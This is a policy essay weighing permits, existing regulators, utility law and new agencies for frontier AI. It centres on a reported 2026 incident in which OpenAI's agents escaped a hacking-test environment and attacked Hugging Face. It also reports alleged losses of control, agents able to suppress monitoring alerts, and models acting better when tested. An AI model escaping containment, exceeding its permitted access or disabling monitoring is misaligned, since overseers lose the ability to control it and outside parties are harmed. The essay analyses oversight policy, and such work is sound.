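The attorneys general had the strongest tools, but they had to start from what the company had announced. Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a general consumer protection law to demand all records related to the intrusion. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand from 15 states. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also issued subpoenas. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's account that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively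 with the office.

OpenAI limited what the independent reports could cover. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. By contrast, the CPUC could have inspected a passenger carrier's records for any period it chose.

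Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement. The DMV took six days to restrict Waymo after the Burlingame incident and 22 days to suspend Cruise. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. The suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

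A judge could eventually impose conditions as specific as the DMV's. But the judge would have to learn the technology from each side's experts, and the state would have to prove its case before getting a permanent order. By contrast, a permit holder that refused to explain such an incident could lose its permit for that reason alone.

Bonta had an earlier chance to set conditions on OpenAI, when it restructured in 2025. The company began as a nonprofit, and the Attorney General supervises charitable assets, so it needed the office's agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising Politico, reports that the agreement bound OpenAI to security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model. This resembles a permit with conditions, but the company reviews its own models, the agreement covers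 only one developer, and the state had most of its leverage before it signed.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, the latter of which critics called technically infeasible. An audit might have found a weak test environment. A shutdown switch would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had used it in time.

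### A model, a company or a use

A regulator issuing permits for frontier AI would first have to decide whether each permit covers a model, a developer or a use.

A permit for each model looks closest to the DMV's permit for particular vehicles, but a model is much less stable than a car. The developer can retrain it within weeks, connect it to new tools or change its instructions, any of which can change what it does. Anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it elsewhere. The CPUC took between 42 and 241 days to approve Waymo's service and its expansions. If each version of a model took that long to approve, the developer would often have replaced it before the regulator finished.

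Existing bodies are best suited to issuing permits for specific uses of AI, because each already knows its own field. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals is one such permit. A medical board, a bank regulator and a utility commission could each control what a general model does in its own sector. Such permits would not have covered the July incident, because no customer was using the agents.

A permit for the developer would fill that gap. Since 2015, cryptocurrency companies have needed a licence from New York's Department of Financial Services to do business with New Yorkers. The department examines them at least every two years, and they must get written approval before introducing a materially new product or activity. A frontier developer could hold a similar permit covering its security, testing and monitoring, and would need further approval only for specified steps, such as releasing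 a much more capable model. SB 53 already identifies the companies that would need a permit.

### Testing a model before it leaves the building

The DMV's entry test counts miles, so it would not work for frontier AI. A model that writes code in one minute and gives medical advice in the next has no unit of use equivalent to a mile, and there is no human rate of breaking out of test environments to compare it with.

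Counting tasks instead of miles still leaves rare failures hard to rule out. If a model completes 10,000 realistic tasks without once trying to get around its restrictions, the developer can be 95 percent confident, by the same rule of three, that it would try in fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, up to about 300 attempts a day would still be consistent with that result. The rule assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model share its weaknesses, and agents working together can influence each other. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise.

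The DMV's sequence of stages, which begins on a test track, is more useful. A developer's equivalent of the track is an isolated set of computers. The July incident was an escape from such a set, during a test in which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks. Developers have good reason to test this way, since a test with the filters on would understate what a model can do. But this makes the test itself dangerous, so a permit would have to begin earlier for a model than for a car.

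SB 53 does not require developers to publish a report on a model until they release it, and its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. Large developers must assess the risks of internal use, but the state receives only a summary. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI has an interest in rules that would also bind its rivals, but its request would address this gap.

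A workable entry test would therefore examine the test environment before the model. Outside specialists could look for a route from the environment to the internet, check that someone with authority to stop the test is watching, and confirm that the agents can't change the stored logs. Like the DMV's 30-second rule for emergency calls, these requirements are easy for an inspector to check. Later stages could resemble the removal of a safety driver, with the model working first for a limited group of staff under close monitoring, then for selected customers, and then for the public.

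### What a safety case would have to argue

The safety case carries over better than anything else in the vehicle rules because it does not depend on miles driven. SB 53's framework covers many of the same topics as the DMV's fourteen elements. It must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, secures its systems, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and handles a model that gets around oversight. Unlike the safety case, the framework does not need anyone's approval, so a developer can set itself a weak standard and comply with the law by meeting it.

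Under the DMV's scheme, a reviewer can refuse a badly argued case. A reviewer of frontier models would also have to consider what kind of argument the developer makes. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished several kinds, including the argument that a model cannot cause a disaster even if it tries, and the argument that its surroundings would stop it. Arguments from inability stop holding as models improve. Arguments from containment depend on the surroundings, and one escape shows that they were wrong about at least one environment.

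The safety case for a self-driving car gets stronger as the cars drive the same streets for years, but the case for a frontier model can get weaker over that time because the next model may be able to do things the last one could not. A permit should therefore require a new safety case whenever a model scores above a stated level on tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not the company plans to release it. The DMV's rules don't require a new safety case for a software update, and leaving out that requirement would be a much bigger mistake for frontier AI.

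The regulator also has no agreed level of acceptable risk. The DMV judges whether a car poses an "unreasonable risk" and can at least compare injury rates. SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and there are no past AI events of that size on which to base an estimate. Two competent reviewers could disagree by a factor of a hundred about a model's chance of causing one. This is a reason to give most weight to the parts of the safety case that someone can test, such as whether the monitoring catches planted attempts to evade it.

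### Reporting near misses

The DMV's new measures, such as hard braking, record events short of a crash. SB 53 mostly leaves out comparable events. Three of its four incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth is hard to apply. If the 80 losses of control in the state's complaint occurred, they were near misses, and the law does not clearly require a report of any of them.

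A permit could list the events that count as serious incidents, so the company would not have to judge whether a catastrophe had become more likely. The list could include an agent reaching a network it had no permission to use, using someone else's credentials, or switching off its own monitoring. Boone quotes Bonta's complaint that, a month before the suit, OpenAI itself reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrower. It covers conduct that could defeat a third party's security and expose its confidential data, so it would exclude an agent that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI.

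Companies will object that such a list would flood the regulator with trivial events. The CPUC answered a similar objection by setting its two-minute threshold for stopped cars. A frontier regulator could ask for monthly totals of minor events and individual reports of serious ones within three days, which is New York's deadline. Confidentiality is easier to justify for these reports than for reports of a taxi blocking a street, because a detailed report might teach others how to repeat an attack. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests for this reason. But this means only the office's own staff can check whether the reports are honest, and the office has no power to inspect.

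Employees may give regulators better information than any form. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical risks if they tell the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the Act. The Attorney General must publish annual summaries of those reports starting in January 2027. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed. Contractors often run tests, so a permit condition could usefully extend the protection to them.

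### Restricting a model and allowing it back

A regulator can restrict a model more precisely than it can restrict a taxi if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the company can change every copy at once. The company could remove the model's internet access, withdraw it from certain customers or stop one kind of test. After the July incident, a permit agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop testing hacking ability on any machine with a route to the internet, without restricting ChatGPT. Such an order would have resembled the freeway restriction on Waymo.

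Changing or revoking a permit can't recall a model whose weights the developer has published. People who have downloaded it keep their copies, and some will be in other countries. The regulator's one real decision on such a model comes before release, so it has to be much surer of its answer than it would be for a model whose weights stay private. Regulators also have less control over developers in another state or abroad. California can restrict what such a company sells to Californians, but it has little power over a test that a company with no Californian office or customers runs on a server in Texas.

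Restoring permission is harder for frontier AI than for cars. Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars now recognise construction zones, and the same cars will meet the same kinds of zones next year. OpenAI could show that its repaired test environment can contain the agents that escaped from the old one, but this would be weaker evidence about the next model, which may find a flaw that its predecessor missed. The regulator could let testing resume but require the developer to repeat the escape exercise with each more capable model, with an outside observer present.

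Developers replace their products so often that a company could retire a restricted model and release a successor under another name. A restriction would therefore have to apply to the developer and the activity, as the cryptocurrency licence does, and last until the developer had fixed the problem that prompted it.

Existing bodies would need new staff to do this. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Attorney General Bonta's office was building in-house expertise through an AI oversight and accountability programme. But a prosecutor's office prepares cases about past events, which is different work from reviewing a safety case before a test.

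### Treating AI as a public utility

Some people propose regulating AI developers under the kind of law that governs electricity companies. Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, for example, have argued for applying particular tools from utility law, such as a ban on discriminating between customers, to companies that supply models, chips and cloud computing.

Utility law grew out of markets in which customers had no alternative supplier. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses, which farmers could hardly avoid using. A modern utility usually needs a regulatory commission's permission to enter the market. It must serve everyone in its territory who pays, may not favour some customers without good reason, and charges prices that the commission has approved.

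California's constitution lets the Legislature add new classes of company to the list of public utilities, so an ordinary statute, with no constitutional amendment, could place frontier developers under the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Without such a statute, the CPUC has no authority over them, because chatbots are not a transport or power service.

The duty to serve would help protect hospitals and small businesses that come to depend on one developer's model. Without it, the developer could raise the price, withdraw the model at short notice or give its own products better access than competitors get. A commission could require a year's notice and equal terms. Price control is harder to justify while several developers compete and customers can switch between them.

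The same duty to serve everyone could harm safety. A developer that suspects a customer of preparing an attack wants to cut off access at once, but the duty would give the customer grounds to complain. A commission could write an exception for suspected misuse, but the developer would then decide who deserved service, which is the power the duty was meant to limit.

Commissions usually set prices that let a utility recover its costs and earn a return on its capital. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this gives the utility an incentive to use too much capital. A frontier developer's capital is mostly computing power, so regulating its prices this way could encourage it to build larger data centres and train larger models than it would under competition.

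Utility commissions have one power relevant to the July incident, which is to order a company to change unsafe practices and equipment. A legislature could in principle extend that power to test environments. But a state could adopt this safety part of utility law without the duty to serve or the price rules. Classifying AI companies as utilities would also do little by itself to guarantee safety, since PG&E's pipeline in San Bruno exploded under full utility regulation.

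### Control over data centre power

Large models need large amounts of electricity, and state commissions already set the terms on which data centres get it. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A Texas law of June 2025 lets the grid operator cut off new customers of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency, and requires those customers to disclose whether they have asked for the same connection elsewhere in the state.

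These rules protect other customers from higher bills and blackouts. A commission would probably exceed its authority if it refused a connection because it thought the customer's software was dangerous, since legislatures have given it power over electricity service. Utilities also have a duty to connect customers who meet the published terms. The federal government may take over some of this regulation. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider rules for large customers that connect directly to the transmission grid.

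If a legislature did give a commission that authority, the commission could use SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations to estimate what to look for. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run needs about 97 gigawatt-hours. Completing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips drawing a steady 45 megawatts.

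An electricity company would see the load from training a model just over the SB 53 threshold, but that load would fall below the Texas threshold of 75 megawatts. It also shrinks every year as newer chips do more work with the same power. A developer can split a training run between sites. Meter readings also do not show whether a company is training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions.

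Cutting off electricity is a poor way to respond to an AI incident. If a commission had cut power to the data centre where OpenAI's agents were running, it would also have shut down everything else at the site, and OpenAI could have moved the agents to another data centre within hours. Some developers also do not depend on the grid. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre. Because turbines pollute the air, xAI needed a permit for 15 of them, which the county health department issued in July 2025. The department could limit the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions but had no authority over the AI model.

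Electricity records could still help a regulator that licensed developers by other means. If a company declared no large training run but one of its sites drew 45 megawatts around the clock for three months, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation. Commissions already receive much of this information from utilities, and passing it to a frontier AI office would cost very little.

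## Choosing between an existing body and a new agency

No agency could have limited OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 without going to court. Lawyers had warned of gaps like this long before frontier models existed, and several proposed a new agency to fill them.

### Proposals for a new agency

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made one of the earliest proposals for a new agency in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He argued that the regulators of drones, surgical robots and driverless cars all needed the same knowledge and were acquiring it separately. When Toyota drivers reported cars that sped up on their own, the federal Department of Transportation had to ask NASA whether the electronics were at fault, because its own vehicle safety agency lacked the engineers. The commission would have advised regulators, funded research and helped courts.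 Calo did not want it to write rules, at least at first, so it resembles a shared technical office more than a licensing agency.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer compared legislatures, courts and agencies in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Legislatures can set goals but lack technical knowledge, and courts consider a system only after it has hurt someone. An agency can hire specialists and act earlier. Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe without banning uncertified ones, so a slow agency would not keep products off the market. The maker of a certified system would be liable for harm only if the victim proved it had been careless, while the maker of an uncertified system would be liable even if it had been careful. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability does little to deter a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

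Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes something closer to a permit system. A new agency would classify algorithms, set standards for them and require the riskiest to be approved before sale. Tutt argued that courts would struggle with algorithms whose workings are hard to explain and whose harm is spread thinly across many people. His model is drug regulation, where Congress began requiring proof of safety before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

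Later proposals concentrate on frontier developers. One of the most detailed is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The paper proposes turning the federal AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into an independent agency with commissioners from both parties and fees from the companies it regulates. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Data centres able to perform more than 10^17 operations a second and companies building applications on a licensed model would also need licences. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

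The data centre threshold is far too low. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips reach it, and at 40 percent efficiency they would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Many universities and ordinary companies own that number of chips, so the agency would spend much of its early effort on operators that cannot train a frontier model. A threshold a hundred times higher would still cover any site that could finish such a run in a month.

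ControlAI has a better argument for taking the institute out of the Commerce Department, though it accepts that Congress might leave it there. A department that exists largely to help American business has a reason to go easy on a leading American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split it in 1974.

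Steamboat regulation is an older example of why a central body can help. In 1838 Congress required inspections but didn't define what counted as safe, and it let local federal judges appoint the inspectors. Standards varied from place to place, and most people who knew boilers well had money in the business. A law of 1852 set detailed tests but left enforcement local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871, and the Coast Guard does that work today. The lesson for AI is mainly about enforcement, since the *Sultana* was already breaking the law.

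### Arguments for relying on existing bodies

The R Street Institute argues that a new AI agency would have little specialised knowledge to collect. AI systems share a common core of technology, but judging a particular use requires knowledge of the field. A policing tool and a music app pose different risks, and dozens of agencies already understand their own fields. An agency in charge of every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and make choices that belong to Congress.

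This is a good objection to Tutt's agency, which would cover algorithms in general. It is much weaker against a body that oversees only frontier developers, because whether an agent can escape a test environment is a technical question that isn't specific to any industry. The R Street Institute would fill gaps by strengthening agencies that know the industry where companies use AI, but no such agency exists for tests inside a developer.

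Tom Wheeler proposes an agency that would issue no licences. In the Brookings article, he draws on the Federal Communications Commission's experience with more than three million radio licences. Over time, broadcasters shed many of their public duties but kept their protection from rivals. Wheeler also expects "pirate AI". The commission uses direction-finding vehicles to find illegal radio stations, and once traced one to a laptop and transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, but a downloaded AI model gives off no such signal.

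The comparison with radio has limits. Two stations cannot share a frequency, so a radio licence has to exclude someone, but an AI regulator could license every developer that passes its tests, as the DMV does with drivers. Wheeler is right about downloaded models, but training the largest models still takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide.

In comments to the White House in 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended that agencies gather evidence before writing new AI rules, and that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety apply in the meantime. It argued that a premature rule is hard to undo. Its main example is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for the people aboard unless a serious accident happened, and private companies went on to build reusable rockets.

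The FAA example supports requiring a permit for dangerous AI tests. The FAA licensed every launch to protect people on the ground, and only the passengers, who had signed a consent form, lacked detailed rules to protect them. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be bystanders who had not consented to the risk.

ICLE also concedes that existing rules fit AI badly. Federal standards require a car's brakes to work by foot control. In January 2018, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car, and the vehicle safety agency took 15 months to invite public comment. The company withdrew the request in 2020, before getting an answer. Relying on an existing body therefore often means rewriting its rules first.

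### How long each takes to start

An existing body ought to be able to start sooner, since it already has offices and lawyers. The record is less clear.

| Body | What the law did | Law adopted | First milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Gave an existing agency power over autonomous vehicles | September 2012 | Testing rules in force, September 2014 | 24 months |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Created a new agency | November 2020 | First rules approved, March 2023 | 29 months |
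| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Created a federal agency, partly from existing offices | July 2010 | Opened, July 2011 | 12 months |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Split the regulators from the Atomic Energy Commission | October 1974 | Opened, January 1975 | 3 months |

Opening an office is easier than writing a rule, so only the two Californian cases can be compared directly. The DMV issued rules five months faster than the privacy agency, but it didn't bring in rules for cars with nobody aboard until April 2018. An existing body is much faster only when it needs no new law, as when the CPUC licensed driverless taxis under its rules for limousines. The nuclear regulator opened quickly because it inherited staff, rules and licences. An agency built from CAISI would inherit some staff but no rules to enforce.

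### Coordination, registration and private overseers

Several proposals avoid choosing between one new regulator and many existing ones. The simplest is a coordinating office. ICLE wants the White House budget office to issue joint guidance on how existing statutes apply to AI, so that agencies do not duplicate or contradict each other. Coordination would cost little and would help a hospital that answers to three regulators. But it cannot fill gaps in the agencies' authority, because the coordinating office has no more authority than they do.

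A new agency can duplicate existing regulation. Under ControlAI's plan, a company selling a medical chatbot would need the new agency's application licence as well as any medical approval. The plan limits this duplication by automatically approving applications that closely resemble licensed ones.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, would start with a register of the most advanced AI models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the plan, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large these models are, what data they used, how they tested them and what they know about the risks. They would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that the model is registered, just as employers check a worker's right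 to work, so suspending a registration would quickly cut the model off from its commercial customers.

The register would give officials a reason to hire and train specialists before Congress decides what else to regulate, and Hadfield expects it could grow into an agency if the evidence supported creating one. The register would also cover foreign developers that want American customers. But registration applies when a developer wants to deploy a model, so it would probably have missed the July incident, as SB 53 did.

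**Regulatory markets.** Hadfield has also proposed, with Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic, that governments license private regulators (Hadfield and Clark 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). Under their proposal, a legislature would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which would choose its own methods. Competition would reward regulators that invent better tools, such as software that continuously audits a bank's AI system. A regulator could hold licences in several states or countries, so the system could cross borders more easily than an agency can.

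The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would audit each private regulator's results and could withdraw its licence.

Such an audit works for frequent events such as fraud, but it would fail for catastrophes. If a private regulator oversaw ten developers for five years without a disaster, the government could use the rule of three to rule out only a risk above 6 percent per developer per year. It could not tell from results whether the regulator was good or lucky. It would have to examine the regulator's methods, which would require the specialists it had hoped to avoid hiring.

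A legislature can also reduce the work of regulating AI by narrowing whom the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as companies, much as financial supervisors regulate financial firms, and select them by measures such as annual spending on AI research. They point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. States might also count these operations differently, for example by including or ignoring failed runs, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

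By their count, the United States has five to ten such firms, so a supervisor could be small. Assigning ten specialists to each of ten firms would cost $23 million a year, or $2.3 million a firm, at the Air Resources Board's $230,000 a post. That is less than half a percent of the $500 million in revenue above which SB 53 counts a developer as large. A spending threshold would miss a small company that copied a dangerous model cheaply, so the supervisor would need the power to add such a company by name.

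### Federal attempts to override state laws

A state can restrict taxis on its own streets without affecting its neighbours, but a rule on how companies train models affects every state where people use them. ICLE cites a Californian law that requires developers to publish documentation of their training data. Developers don't train a separate model for California, so the state has in effect set a national rule. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on the design, training and testing of models but keep general consumer protection law in place.

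President Trump took up this argument after Congress rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. That December he issued an executive order requiring a review of state AI laws and a proposal for a federal framework, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court can.

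The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (March 2026) advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, alongside industry-written standards. According to PYMNTS, the administration also wanted to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called inherently interstate.

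Together, these recommendations would leave frontier development without a regulator. Existing federal agencies mostly supervise products and uses, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, and laws like SB 53 would be at risk. The point about interstate effects is sound, but it supports having a federal regulator, and the framework ruled out creating a new one.

The administration later issued an executive order that slightly enlarged the government's role. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, welcomed the order in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Neither the order nor the accord created an agency that issues permits.

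Congress has considered narrower overrides. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would displace state child safety laws only where they directly conflict with federal ones, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, though one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit would force Congress to revisit the issue. But California's DMV and its privacy agency each needed two years or more to produce their first rules, so a new federal regulator could spend most of the three years without any. By September, members still had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

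### A proposed California commission

*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission, which would have dealt with job losses, threats to democracy and concentrated power as well as safety. The commission would have decided which models were powerful enough to cover and reviewed that decision at least once a year. It could also have required its approval before a risky increase in a model's abilities. California had no such commission by December 2026.

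The text shows why lawmakers hand technical details to an agency. Until the commission wrote its own criteria, one sign of a significant increase would have been a 20 percent gain on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model that already scores 90 percent cannot improve by that much. The commission could have replaced the test, but a statute that voters passed is usually much harder to change.

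It also shows the risk of a tight timetable. The interim definition of a covered model would have lasted at most 150 days after the commission opened, except for companies already registered under it. If the commission had taken as long as the privacy agency did to write its first rules, newer companies would have gone uncovered for about two years. To be covered, a company would also have needed its main research base, or at least 100 frontier AI staff, in California, so it could have escaped regulation by moving people elsewhere.

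### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

Some of Anthropic's proposals name a federal regulator more clearly than others. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing modelled on the FAA's. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws. According to Tom's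 Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

Commerce probably could not have used that power in July, because the damage to Hugging Face was far below the threshold. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, so the department would do better to choose the evaluator and bill the developer.

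Amodei's outline of 30 November is broader. Stanton (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, organisations they license, or both would test the models. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Evaluators would work inside each company, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei also wants the law to moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

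The outline names no particular agency, so it doesn't settle whether to use an existing body or create a new one. But it would cover tests like OpenAI's, because the blocking power extends to training and internal use. "Unacceptable risk" is as vague as the DMV's "unreasonable risk". Amodei accepts that a well-defined administrative process must govern such decisions. A permit agency's proceedings could provide that process, though the CPUC's usual timetable would be too slow.

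Anthropic has an interest in the result because the rules would bind both it and its competitors. David Karpf, a critic of Amodei's September essay, argues that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose penalties (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). The power to block models in the November outline partly addresses that criticism. Private evaluators without that power would depend on the company's goodwill, as METR did in July.

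Regulating AI through any federal body would require votes that Congress may not have. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the meantime, states could let the offices that already receive developers' reports inspect companies and restrict dangerous tests.

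### A decision table

When the rows in this table favor different columns, the first row should usually take priority, because speed and expertise are of little use to an agency without authority. Driverless taxis fit the first column, and AI systems that treat patients fit the second. Testing of frontier models fits the third, preferably at the federal level, but an expanded state office is a reasonable substitute while Congress is deadlocked.

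| Test | Use an existing body as it is | Expand an existing body | Create a new agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated activity | Companies already need its permit | It knows the field, but its law leaves out the software or the developer | No agency regulates the activity |
| Time available | Months | About two years | Two to three years, or less if it takes over an existing office |
| Gaps and duplication | One agency covers the whole risk | Two or three agencies share it and can agree who leads | The risk falls between agencies, or many would each have to judge the same models |
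| Expertise | Current staff can judge it with occasional outside help | Fees can pay for a team of 10 to 20 specialists | The work needs a larger permanent staff |
| Purpose | Its duties do not conflict | A separate office with its own budget can contain a conflict | The likely host's main job is to promote the industry |
| Reach | The harm and the company's business stay within the state | Other states will adopt matching rules | The harm crosses state lines or the company can easily move, so the agency should be federal |
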